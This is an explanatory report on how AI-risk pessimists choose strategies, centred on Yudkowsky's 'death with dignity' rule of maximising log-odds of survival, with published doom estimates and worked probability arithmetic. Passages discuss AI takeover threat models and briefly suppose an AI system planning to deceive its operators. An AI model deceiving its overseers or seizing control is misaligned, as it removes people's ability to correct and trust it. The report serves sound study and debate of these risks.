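# How to choose an AI strategy when every available route looks likely to fail

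## The problem: three routes, all with low odds

Some people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) think humanity will probably not survive the arrival of machines much more intelligent than humans. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Nate Soares, its president. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis. In this report, a "pessimist" is anyone who thinks that AI, on the present course, will probably destroy humanity or take control of its future.

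Pessimists about AI often discuss three routes by which humanity might survive: an international halt to building more capable AI, the enhancement of human intelligence, and safety work inside the AI companies. People who back one of these routes often expect it to fail, but think the others are even more likely to fail. The usual advice, to pick the plan that will probably work, doesn't help them, so they have had to look for other rules for choosing.

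### Why pessimists expect disaster

Engineers make a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, by running a training program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the output scores well. Nobody can look at those numbers and tell how the system will behave. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a system trained to succeed at hard tasks will come to pursue goals, and that these will not be the goals its makers had in mind. Similarly, evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced humans who crave ice cream. Such a mismatch is a nuisance in a weak system, but they expect it to be fatal in a superintelligence, a system better than every human at almost every mental task, because nobody knows how to steer such a system and nobody could stop it. They think that solving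 the alignment problem, which means getting an AI to pursue the ends its makers intend, is beyond "anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill".

Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but pessimists think that with AI there may be no second try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building a space probe, whose defects often show up only after launch. A company can safely test an AI that is too weak to kill its testers. They say that expecting the same methods to work on an AI strong enough to kill them is like expecting a probe to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. It is not an established fact that there will be no second try, or that tests on weaker AI will fail to carry over. Kraus objects that their book never shows why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI past the point of no return. Without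 such a break, each generation of systems might help make the next one safe.

### A halt, enhancement and work inside the labs

A halt would be an enforced international stop. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. They believe a single project anywhere is enough to kill everybody, so the treaty has to bind everyone. Soares could therefore imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence, according to a quotation in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). Governments may not act in time. Kraus thinks visible harms from AI could alarm the public and push governments to act, but Yudkowsky and Soares, despite strongly supporting the treaty,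 reply that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks".

Enhancement means making people more intelligent so that they can solve the alignment problem if people at humanity's current level of skill cannot. The candidate methods include selecting embryos, editing genes in adults and running copies of human brains as software. Some people in the field think enough intelligence and time would solve the problem. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, asked AI-risk researchers to imagine ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years of subjective time. One replied that a world willing to wait that long could remove most of the risk. But a child from an embryo selected today would start a research career around 2050, and Soares told an interviewer in October 2026 that he puts the chance that "we don't have a decade" above 50%. Methods for adults would be quicker,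 but nobody has shown that they work. Supporters therefore tend to see enhancement as a way to use the time a halt would provide, so both the halt and enhancement would have to succeed, and each has poor prospects.

Inside-lab work is safety work at, or closely with, the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It aims to make those systems less dangerous. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts possible futures by how much will there is to deal with the problem. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the most favourable case and 75% in the least, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt would put most effort into the less favourable cases in between, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. In one of these, Plan D, a small internal team with a limited share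 of the company's computing power tries to do enough research for a plausibly safe handover to AI systems. Supporters' main doubt is that a company in a race may give the team very little and ignore what it finds. A respondent to Bensinger who put the risk at 66% had a similar fear, that the builders might apply a known solution badly or not at all, or that safety might always reduce capability, so that competition would push it out.

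### Published odds

In 2014 the *Financial Times* paraphrased Soares as saying there was only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose into double digits for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and then fell again.

The best evidence of opinion within MIRI is a survey that Bensinger, who worked there, sent to about 117 people across the field in May 2021, including 17 at MIRI. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Five MIRI researchers answered, giving 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98%, while the median among all 44 respondents was 30%. These five may not be typical of MIRI, but even at the most pessimistic organisation in the field, their estimates of the chance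 of avoiding the bad outcome ranged from about one in three to one in fifty.

Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic. In 2022 he wrote a post proposing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy because he thought survival was out of reach. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky later told the columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. According to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given an estimate as high as 99.99%.

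Other recent statements are closer to the middle. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives about 50% that "we all die" and calls for a pause now (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in autumn 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% (quoted in Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Scribner lists 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave no figure but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (reported in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction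 warning*). Most of these people are very worried but are not pessimists in the sense defined above.

Part of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher on the alignment team of a major AI lab gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity.

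Many AI researchers reject the premise. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. Of the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and only one in ten put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 25% or more. The median rose to 10% when the question named humans' inability to control future AI as the cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Only 15% of the people invited took part, and the answers, from autumn 2023, are now three years old. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, considers AI doom "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that experts disagree partly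 because many of them have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. That may be true, but the people who know those ideas best often took them up because they were already worried.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Irving disclaims any precision and gives 50% to reflect how many basic disputes remain open. Yudkowsky dislikes it when people trade figures for "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of catastrophe. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a thread from August 2025, he says he would rather hear which minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction. Nobody can tell a 2% chance of survival from a 4% one on this evidence, so a rule that leads to different choices at 2% and 4% is of little use.

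### Odds, bits and the success curve

The pessimists' own rules use a few terms from probability theory. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of survival. The *probability* of survival, p, measures how likely it is on a scale from 0 to 1, so here p is 0.2. The *odds* are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), which here is 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, measured in *bits* when the logarithm is in base 2. The base-2 logarithm of 1/4 is −2, so a 20% chance is −2 bits. An even chance is 0 bits, and anything better than even is positive.

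One more bit doubles the odds. For example, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%, rather than to 40%. When the probability is small, doubling the odds nearly doubles it. The table converts some of the estimates above, treating each as a chance of survival, although they are estimates of different events.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log-odds in bits | Chance after one more bit |
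|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Irving) | 1 to 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 34% (most hopeful of the five at MIRI) | about 1 to 2 | −1.0 | 51% |
| 5% (Soares, 2014) | 1 to 19 | −4.2 | 9.5% |
| 2% (least hopeful of the five at MIRI) | 1 to 49 | −5.6 | 3.9% |
| 0.5% (Yudkowsky) | 1 to 199 | −7.6 | 1.0% |
| 0.01% (Yampolskiy) | 1 to 9,999 | −13.3 | 0.02% |

*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that log-odds stretch out probabilities near zero and one. Yudkowsky's 0.5% and the 5% attributed to Soares differ by less than five percentage points but more than three bits. An increase from 34% to 50% is 16 percentage points but only about one bit.

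Plotting the probability of success against the log-odds gives an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + 2^(−x)), where x is the log-odds in bits. Pessimists call it the logistic success curve, after Yudkowsky's 2017 MIRI dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The curve is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends. One extra bit adds 17 percentage points to a 50% chance, one point to a 1% chance, and half a point to a 99% chance. Pessimists like Yudkowsky place humanity far along the flat left end, where even excellent work hardly raises the probability.

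*Expected value* is a different measure. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is 0.001 times the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive.

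### What a decision rule has to settle

Someone who accepts the premise, and has one career or one budget to commit, needs to answer four questions. First, what should they maximise? Expected lives saved and bits of log-odds can rank the same two projects differently. Second, should they plan for the mainline, the course of events they think most likely, or for a less likely world in which a favourite scheme would succeed? Third, which acts, such as lying to the public or sabotaging a laboratory, should they rule out even if they think everyone is about to die? Fourth, when is a chance too small to pursue? The same multiplication that gives eight million expected lives for a tenth of a percentage point gives eight thousand for one chance in a million, and most people stop trusting it at some point as the chance shrinks.

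## Maximising the log-odds of survival

In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed that people who expect humanity to lose should judge a project by how much it adds to humanity's log-odds of survival. He called this quantity "dignity". A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit, even if the chance rounds to 0% both before and after. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish grants this aim for the sake of argument but finds the frame of mind Yudkowsky recommends for pursuing it depressing. The aim also has problems of its own, most of them mathematical.

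### One bit at different odds

The table shows three changes, each worth about one bit. The last column multiplies the gain in probability by the 8.3 billion people now alive.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1 to 999, then 1 to 499 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 8.3 million |
| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99, then 1 to 49 | 1.01 | 1 | 83 million |
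| 50% to 66.7% | 1 to 1, then 2 to 1 | 1.00 | 16.7 | 1.4 billion |

Yudkowsky had already used this scale in his 2017 dialogue for MIRI, though for a different purpose. Amber, an investor, wants Coral, a security expert, to advise a drone company whose founder doesn't take security seriously. Amber thinks that raising the company's chance of building a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Coral replies that hard work on such a project multiplies the odds and can't just add ten percentage points. Some tactful advice might improve the odds from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against. That is a gain of 2.3 bits, and reaching 10% would take more than seven such improvements.

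Coral concludes that people have to give up on what they can't save. She says it would make more sense to work on a project with a 15% chance of success and look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%. But going from 15% to 30% gains only 1.3 bits, so someone who wanted to gain as many bits as possible would choose the drone company. In 2017 Yudkowsky used log-odds to describe what effort achieves but had Coral use plain probability to decide whether the effort was worthwhile, whereas in 2022 he made gaining bits the goal.

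### When the rule agrees with plain probability

If each plan has a single known chance of leading to survival, it makes no difference whether a person maximises the probability of survival or its log-odds. Suppose one plan's chance, p, is higher than another's, q. Then p/(1 − p) is greater than q/(1 − q), because it has a larger numerator and a smaller denominator. A larger number also has a larger logarithm, so both rules rank the plans in the same order.

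The same would be true of the square of the probability, or any other quantity that rises whenever the probability does. In these cases Yudkowsky's rule leads to the same choices as "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an okay outcome, so it never favours a 1% plan over a 2% plan. The two rules differ only when a person has to do more than rank known chances, for example when deciding how much effort a gain deserves.

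### What a bit is worth

The slope of the success curve gives the exchange rate between log-odds and probability. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and their derivative with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)). Turning this round, a small gain in log-odds raises the probability by

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × ΔL.

A small gain in log-odds raises the probability of survival, p, in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1%. The same small gain therefore adds about 25 times as much probability at 50% as at 1%. For example, a tenth of a bit adds 1.7 percentage points at 50% but only 0.07 at 1%. For a whole bit the ratio is 17, because p(1 − p) changes as p rises.

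Yudkowsky's account of his own working life fits this formula. He wrote in 2022 that he had fought hardest while the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and had burned himself out to some degree. Now that he thought the chance was close to zero, he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard, because the times when the curve is steeper matter more. That is sound reasoning for someone who cares about the probability of survival, but someone who cared only about bits would have no reason to slow down, since a bit gained at 1% would count as much as one gained at 50%.

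People who disagree about where humanity is on the curve will therefore disagree about how much their work is worth, even if they agree on how many bits it adds. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Success without dignity* places humanity well away from the bottom of the curve, in the region where things could go many different ways and extra effort is most valuable. The factor of 25 also assumes that adding a bit takes the same effort everywhere. In a neglected field with easy discoveries still to make, adding a bit may take so little effort that it makes up for the flat slope. A pessimist who uses this argument has to show that the effort is that small.

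Adam Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, looks for a scale on which equal steps deserve equal spending. His example is halving the risk of extinction. If the risk comes from a single event and survival has a fixed value, cutting it from 50% to 25% is worth fifty times as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.5%. If these figures are instead yearly risks that continue until extinction, the first cut raises the expected time left from 2 years to 4, while the second raises it from 100 years to 200, so the second is worth fifty times as much. Pessimists about AI mostly have a single event in mind, the arrival of superintelligence. For a single event, equal steps in log-odds are not equally valuable, so plain probability is the better measure of what a person should spend.

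### Averaging over uncertainty

With many plans, humanity's chance of survival depends on something nobody can know in advance, such as whether a technical idea works. Suppose one such plan is equally likely to leave humanity with a 5% chance or a 0.01% chance, while another gives a known 2% chance.

| | Sure 2% | Even gamble between 5% and 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of survival | 2% | 2.5% |
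| Log-odds of that mean probability | −5.6 bits | −5.3 bits |
| Mean of the log-odds | −5.6 bits | −8.8 bits |

The gamble gives humanity the better chance of surviving. It also has the higher log-odds if one averages the probabilities before converting to log-odds. But if one converts each outcome first, 5% becomes −4.2 bits and 0.01% becomes −13.3 bits, and their average of −8.8 is far worse than the sure plan's −5.6.

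Log-odds are concave below 50%, so each extra percentage point adds fewer bits than the one before. Going from 2% up to 5% gains 1.4 bits, while going from 2% down to 0.01% loses 7.7. Averaging the bits therefore penalises gambles. An even gamble between a 5% and a 0.01% chance of survival averages −8.8 bits, the same as a sure chance of 0.23%, although its overall chance of survival is about 2.5%. Someone who averaged bits would give up the gamble for any sure chance above 0.23%, and so might give up about nine tenths of humanity's chance of survival.

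Above 50% the curve bends the other way, so averaging bits favours gambles and isn't a consistent form of caution. An even gamble between a 95% and a 99.99% chance of survival averages 8.8 bits, compared with 5.6 bits for a sure 98% chance, even though the gamble's mean probability is only 97.5%.

Maximising the mean log-odds also gives great weight to numbers that nobody can estimate. Suppose a critic thinks the bad outcome of the first gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of survival instead of 0.01%. The mean probability stays at 2.5% to one decimal place, but the mean log-odds fall by another 3.3 bits, to −12.1. If the bad outcome means certain extinction, its log-odds are minus infinity, which makes the mean minus infinity too, however unlikely that outcome is and however good the other one is.

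Another problem is that the average log-odds depend on how one describes the plan. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be in a world with a 5% chance of survival or one with a 0.01% chance, so its overall chance is about 2.5%. A free test would show which world it is in. Before the test, the log-odds are −5.3 bits. Afterwards they will be either −4.2 or −13.3, which average −8.8. Someone maximising expected log-odds would refuse the test, and would even give up 3 bits to avoid it. Yet the test does not lower anyone's chance of survival, and its result might help people decide what to do.

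Yudkowsky (2008) explained the underlying mistake in a comment under his post *Zut Allais!*, fourteen years before he proposed the rule. He says that the right way to measure the distance between probabilities depends on the purpose. Log-odds are right for evidence, because they measure how much evidence it takes to move from one belief to another. Expected-utility calculations, which weigh outcomes by how much a person values them, need the ordinary distance, on which going from about 0 to 1% is as far as going from 33% to 34%. A person who uses the wrong distance may change preferences as information comes in and become what economists call a money pump, paying to swap one option for another and then paying to swap back.

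His example comes from the Allais paradox, a pattern in how people choose between gambles. Many people prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. Suppose a die roll first removes the 66% of cases in which they would win nothing either way. The choice is then between a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000 and a certain $24,000, and many people switch to the certain money. They would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the option they started with. A person who averages bits can reverse their preference in the same way. They prefer the 2.5% gamble to the sure 2% when told only the overall chances, but prefer the sure 2% when told that a coin toss will come first.

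The 2022 post gives a unit but doesn't specify which average to take. The simplest reading of "humanity's log-odds" is the log-odds of the overall probability, after averaging over everything one is unsure about. On this reading, the gamble ranks higher, the free test is harmless, and the rule again ranks plans exactly as probability does.

In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky did defend some caution about gambles by comparing survival to betting. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't take one with a 51% chance of doubling the bankroll and a 49% chance of losing all of it. Each bet gains 2% on average, but a gambler who keeps staking everything has only a 0.12% chance of having any money left after ten bets. The standard answer, which John Kelly worked out at Bell Labs in 1956, is to stake whatever fraction of the bankroll makes the bankroll's logarithm grow fastest on average.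 Yudkowsky thought that maximising log-odds in the short term makes sense for the same reason, as a way to reach a high probability of survival in the long term. This reasoning requires that later opportunities also multiply the odds, rather than add directly to the probability, and that there are enough of them to get humanity out of the flat part of the curve.

Suppose that, after the choice between the sure 2% and the gamble, later work adds the same number of bits however the gamble turns out.

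| Bits added later | Final chance after the sure 2% | Final chance after the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 31.5% |

With four or more bits still to come, the sure 2% is better in plain probability. If the gamble has succeeded, later work raises the chance of survival to a level where extra bits begin to add less to it, and if the gamble has failed, even five bits leave a chance of only 0.3%. Averaging the bits can therefore lead to the right choice, but only in circumstances that are hard to reconcile with severe pessimism. In 2022 Yudkowsky expected a handful of projects to add a few bits and further bad news to take some away. And anyone who is confident that five more bits are coming should already put the chance of survival near 40%, because the 2% can only be the chance if nobody does anything more.

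### Adding up contributions

Bits are useful partly because people can add them up. If one group's work doubles the odds of survival and another's doubles them again, together they have contributed two bits. This holds when the factor by which each group multiplies the odds doesn't depend on the starting odds.

Under Bayes' rule, people revise a belief by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, takes the logarithm of both sides, which turns the multiplication into addition, so evidence adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. *Log odds are better than probabilities* shows that multiplying probabilities is more awkward, because doubling 10% gives 20%, doubling 50% gives certainty, and doubling anything above 50% is impossible. One can double the odds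 any number of times without the probability passing 100%.

Safety work is meant to change the outcome, and its effects may not add up in log-odds the way pieces of evidence do. They do add up in a simple model where humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research, plus some luck, exceeds an unknown threshold. Suppose luck follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. Then the log-odds of survival equal the quality minus the threshold, divided by a constant. Each unit of quality therefore adds the same number of bits, however high the threshold is. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree about the threshold can still agree on how many bits a piece of research adds.

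Under some assumptions about luck, equal improvements add different amounts to the log-odds of survival. If luck follows a normal distribution and humanity starts three standard deviations below the survival threshold, the first standard deviation of improvement adds 4.1 bits of log-odds, the second adds 3.0 and the third adds 2.4. Howes points out that statisticians use log-odds largely because they are mathematically convenient, and cites a warning that this doesn't make them more realistic than the alternatives.

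A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* suggests a different model, in which each doubling of total effort reduces the risk by some percentage. Suppose the risk starts at 99% and each doubling removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first doubling raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10.9%, a gain of 3.6 bits. The second raises it to 19.8%, a gain of one bit, and the third adds 0.6 bits. The commenter also thinks that 500 people have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 people would have. On this view, people who join later add less than those who joined earlier, so assuming a fixed number of bits per researcher would overstate what later researchers contribute.

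Plans whose stages must all succeed raise another problem. A halt that has to last until enhancement works is a plan of this kind. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, where each later chance assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. Howes works out the log-odds of such a product for layers of defence that must all fail before a disaster causes extinction, and the same algebra applies to stages that must all succeed before humanity survives. If the stages have chances p₁, p₂ and so on, and the overall chance is P, then

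log(P/(1 − P)) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … − log(1 − P).

When P is small, the last term is close to zero, so the log-odds nearly equal the sum of the logarithms of the stage probabilities. For example, three stages at 20% each give an overall chance of 0.8%. The log-odds of that chance are −6.95 bits, and the logarithms sum to −6.97 bits.

So contributions to different stages add up while the overall chance of success is small, provided that everyone measures how much they multiplied the *probability* of their stage. People who measure the *odds* of their stage instead will overstate their contribution. The table shows how adding one bit to the log-odds of a single stage affects a plan with a small overall chance.

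| Chance of the stage before | Chance after one more bit | Bits added to the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 0.07 |

A team that raises a stage's chance of success from 90% to 94.7% doubles the odds for that stage, a gain of one bit, but multiplies the plan's overall chance of success by only about 1.05. If each team reports the bits gained on its own stage, they can add up to a large total while the overall chance hardly improves.

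Even the correct sum breaks down as the plan gets close to success. For someone guessing the code of a lock with three ten-digit dials, learning the first digit raises the chance of guessing right from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a log-odds gain of 3.3 bits. Learning the second raises it to 1 in 10, which adds 3.5 bits. Learning the third makes success certain, which is an infinite gain. Each digit multiplies the probability by ten, so the logarithm of the probability would rise by the same amount each time.

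Bits are a poor way to assign credit when any one of several independent plans would be enough for survival, because the same plan adds fewer bits when humanity's chances are already higher. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival and someone starts a separate plan that also has a 1% chance of working. The total rises to about 2%, so the new plan adds one bit. If humanity's chance had been 20%, the same plan would have raised it to 20.8% and added only 0.07 bits. Measured in percentage points, the plan's contribution is nearly the same in both cases, at about 1 point in the first and 0.8 in the second.

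### What the unit makes easier to see, and what it hides

The best argument for counting in bits is that it makes changes in small chances easier to see. Most people have little sense of the difference between 0.01% and 0.02%, and a report that rounds both to zero makes the work behind the change look pointless. Measured in bits, that change is a gain of about one bit, the same as going from 50% to 66.7%. Each contributor can also see a share of the progress, which Yudkowsky hoped would help people keep working.

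Bits also help people with very different estimates of the risk compare their views. Suppose researchers make a major breakthrough in understanding what AI systems know. Someone who thought the risk was 20% might lower it to 10% and say the breakthrough had halved the danger. Someone who thought the risk was 99% might lower it to 98% and say it had barely helped. In log-odds of survival, the first change is 1.2 bits and the second is 1.0, so they agree fairly closely about the breakthrough. They disagree about how much else has to go right. Most of what they could usefully tell each other is about the breakthrough, and percentages make it hard to separate that from their disagreement.

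But a person comparing this work with other things they could do with their life needs to know the starting chance of survival, which bits leave out. Suppose someone's whole career would add a thousandth of a bit. If the chance of survival is 50%, the career saves about 1.4 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. At 1% it saves about 57,000, at 0.01% about 575, and at one in a million about six. If the same person could save a thousand lives for certain as an engineer building water systems, then on this measure they should choose the safety career at 1% and the water systems at 0.01%, even though the safety career adds the same number of bits in both cases.

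## "Death with dignity" and other ways to keep working

Yudkowsky wrote his 2022 post partly for people who accept this arithmetic but still find it hard to work.

According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary of the post, people who badly want humanity to survive should do whatever has the best chance of achieving that, even if they think nothing they do has a decent chance. But they often give up, and either stay in bed, depressed, or leave research to work at a technology company and spend their salary on short-term pleasures.

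The summary lists three remedies. People can change their psychology so that long odds no longer stop them. They can change their beliefs by persuading themselves that something they do will probably work. Or they can change their goal from survival to raising the log-odds of survival, which is what Yudkowsky proposes. Someone who expects failure can't see any progress towards survival, because it either happens or it doesn't, but under the new goal any work that improves the odds counts as progress.

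Changing one's psychology would be ideal, but people have rarely managed it. Adopting a false belief instead leads to other false beliefs, because people draw conclusions from it. Suppose a researcher thinks a plan has a 2% chance of working and talks themselves up to 50%. They will turn down an alternative with a 5% chance, although it is more than twice as likely to work. They will also underrate bad news. If a test gives a warning that is ten times as likely when a plan will fail as when it will work, the original 2% estimate should fall to 0.2%, but the inflated 50% falls only to 9%.

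Changing the goal is also risky, because the plan that best serves the new goal may not best serve the old one. According to the summary, Yudkowsky is betting that this distorts decisions less than a false belief would. He is right about plans with known chances of success, since log-odds and probability rank them in the same order. A commenter compares the change to soldiers in a battle they expect to lose, who resolve to fight to the last breath without telling themselves that a miracle will save them.

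### What counts as dignified

Many of Yudkowsky's examples are about warnings. One concerns Chris Olah's research on interpretability, the attempt to read what is going on inside an AI system. Yudkowsky expected this work, at best, to let somebody at an AI company give a highly speculative warning that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what they could do and learn that nobody knew. Then they would carry on, because the warning wasn't certain and their rivals were close behind.

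Yudkowsky still thought Olah's work added dignity, because without Olah it was much less likely that anybody would even try. In his least dignified future, humanity builds the fatal system without anyone noticing the danger. It is more dignified if some people try to produce a warning but run out of time, and more dignified again if the managers hear a warning and find reasonable grounds to ignore it. In a still more dignified future, DeepMind and Anthropic both hold back, and Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world about a year later. Everyone dies in all of these futures, but humanity comes closer to surviving in the more dignified ones.

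He judged MIRI's own failed research in the same way. Until someone seriously tried to solve the alignment problem, nobody could know that it was too hard, and a serious attempt might have been enough to solve it. Choosing easy problems that gave an illusion of progress would have been less dignified.

Yudkowsky rejects the usual reading of "dying with dignity" as accepting death, because acceptance would do nothing for humanity's log-odds of survival. He also sees nothing undignified in regretting the end of the world. But he advises against setting one's heart on survival, because people who do that are relying on a reward they probably won't get. He says they can get dignity instead, and that anyone who earns humanity one point of it earns a hundred for themselves.

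Yudkowsky also counts it as dignified to tell people plainly how bad the odds are. If well-meaning people lied to keep everyone calm, nobody could learn anything from what they said. And if an unexpected chance of survival appeared, they would need help from people who no longer had reason to believe them. He is just as opposed to wailing in the streets, which would lead others to associate the belief with people who can't control themselves. He grants that plain talk may drive some people to do unhelpful things. But he had tried for some time not to panic anyone, without much success, and he thinks that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked about the danger.

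Dignity also has a practical purpose. Yudkowsky's picture of the future might be wrong in a way that makes survival easier, and humanity would then need people ready to take advantage of it. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, he called such an event a "miracle", by which he meant a pleasant surprise that his model didn't predict, not an event of negligible probability. Since nobody can say in advance what the surprise will be, he recommends preparing for it by improving humanity's position in the future he expects. One example is assembling a team of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them. He thought no such team existed, and that humanity would plausibly need one to make use of any miracle.

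Suppose there is a 5% chance of a helpful surprise, and humanity would have a 4% chance of being able to use it without preparation, or 40% after years of preparation. The preparation then raises the chance of survival from 0.2% to 2%. That is a gain of more than three bits in log-odds, although the work will look wasted in the 95% of futures where the surprise never comes.

The argument depends on some preparations being useful for many different surprises. That is plausible for a skilled team or a public that already understands the problem, but less so for a safety technique that fits only one kind of AI system. But Yudkowsky thinks surprises more often make things worse. He says that when engineers are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes earlier than they feared. His argument against betting everything on one favourite scheme rests on the same view.

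### Was it an April Fool's joke?

The post appeared on 1 April 2022, and its title announced a new strategy for MIRI. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, and many readers didn't know what to believe.

Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of AI-risk researchers, explained in a comment that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. He said the rest was an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views in his usual loose style, and that "0%" was not meant literally. Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed the comment. Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days of the year, and notes that Yudkowsky often used the phrase in conversations MIRI held in late 2021.

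Bensinger also went through what the title might mean. He said that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low, and that MIRI would act accordingly. But MIRI had not given up, he said, and was still willing to become more hopeful if things improved. He added that MIRI didn't require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and that they chose their own directions without needing approval from Yudkowsky or Soares.

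To explain the timing, Bensinger guessed that both men had grown gloomier and less sure which concrete actions would help, and so had come to put more hope in candid conversation and clear thinking across the field. If he was right, the joke worked against the post's purpose. One reader told Bensinger that a significant minority had found it plausible that MIRI no longer had a coherent strategy.

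### Comparing plans that all look hopeless

A severe pessimist who asks whether each plan will save us gets the same answer every time, and so can't choose between them. One commenter argued that comparing the plans' dignity helps, because people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when they can't see any difference between two tiny chances of survival. If one plan seems worth four units of dignity and another three, they can pick the first, even though both seem to have a 0% chance of success.

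The commenter compares this to a programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are and tidies up the code. Tidying doesn't fix any particular bug, but it makes any bug easier to find. The commenter adds that the approach works only if people take dignity to mean acting sanely and caring whether humanity survives, rather than avoiding a fuss or trying not to look strange.

The argument assumes that people's sense of dignity tracks the chance of survival, and nobody in the discussion offered data on that. It probably does when people are judging whether a team is competent and honest. It may not when the more impressive act is less useful. For example, resigning from an AI company in protest may feel more dignified than staying to write its rules for reporting incidents, but the rules could do more good.

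### "Play to your outs"

In the most prominent comment under the post, a user called AI_WAIFU wrote that a goal of dying with dignity is "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level, whatever the odds. AI_WAIFU didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future, and thought the post would push readers towards "ineffective doomerism". Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, saying it would be more motivating and no less accurate.

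Bensinger liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought the post could keep people who insist on winning from losing sight of reality, and the reply could keep people who aim at a dignified death from losing their motivation. He advised trying several attitudes and keeping whichever worked. Readers' reactions to the post did vary widely. One was brought to tears, while another realised that nobody knew what to do and decided to work on alignment.

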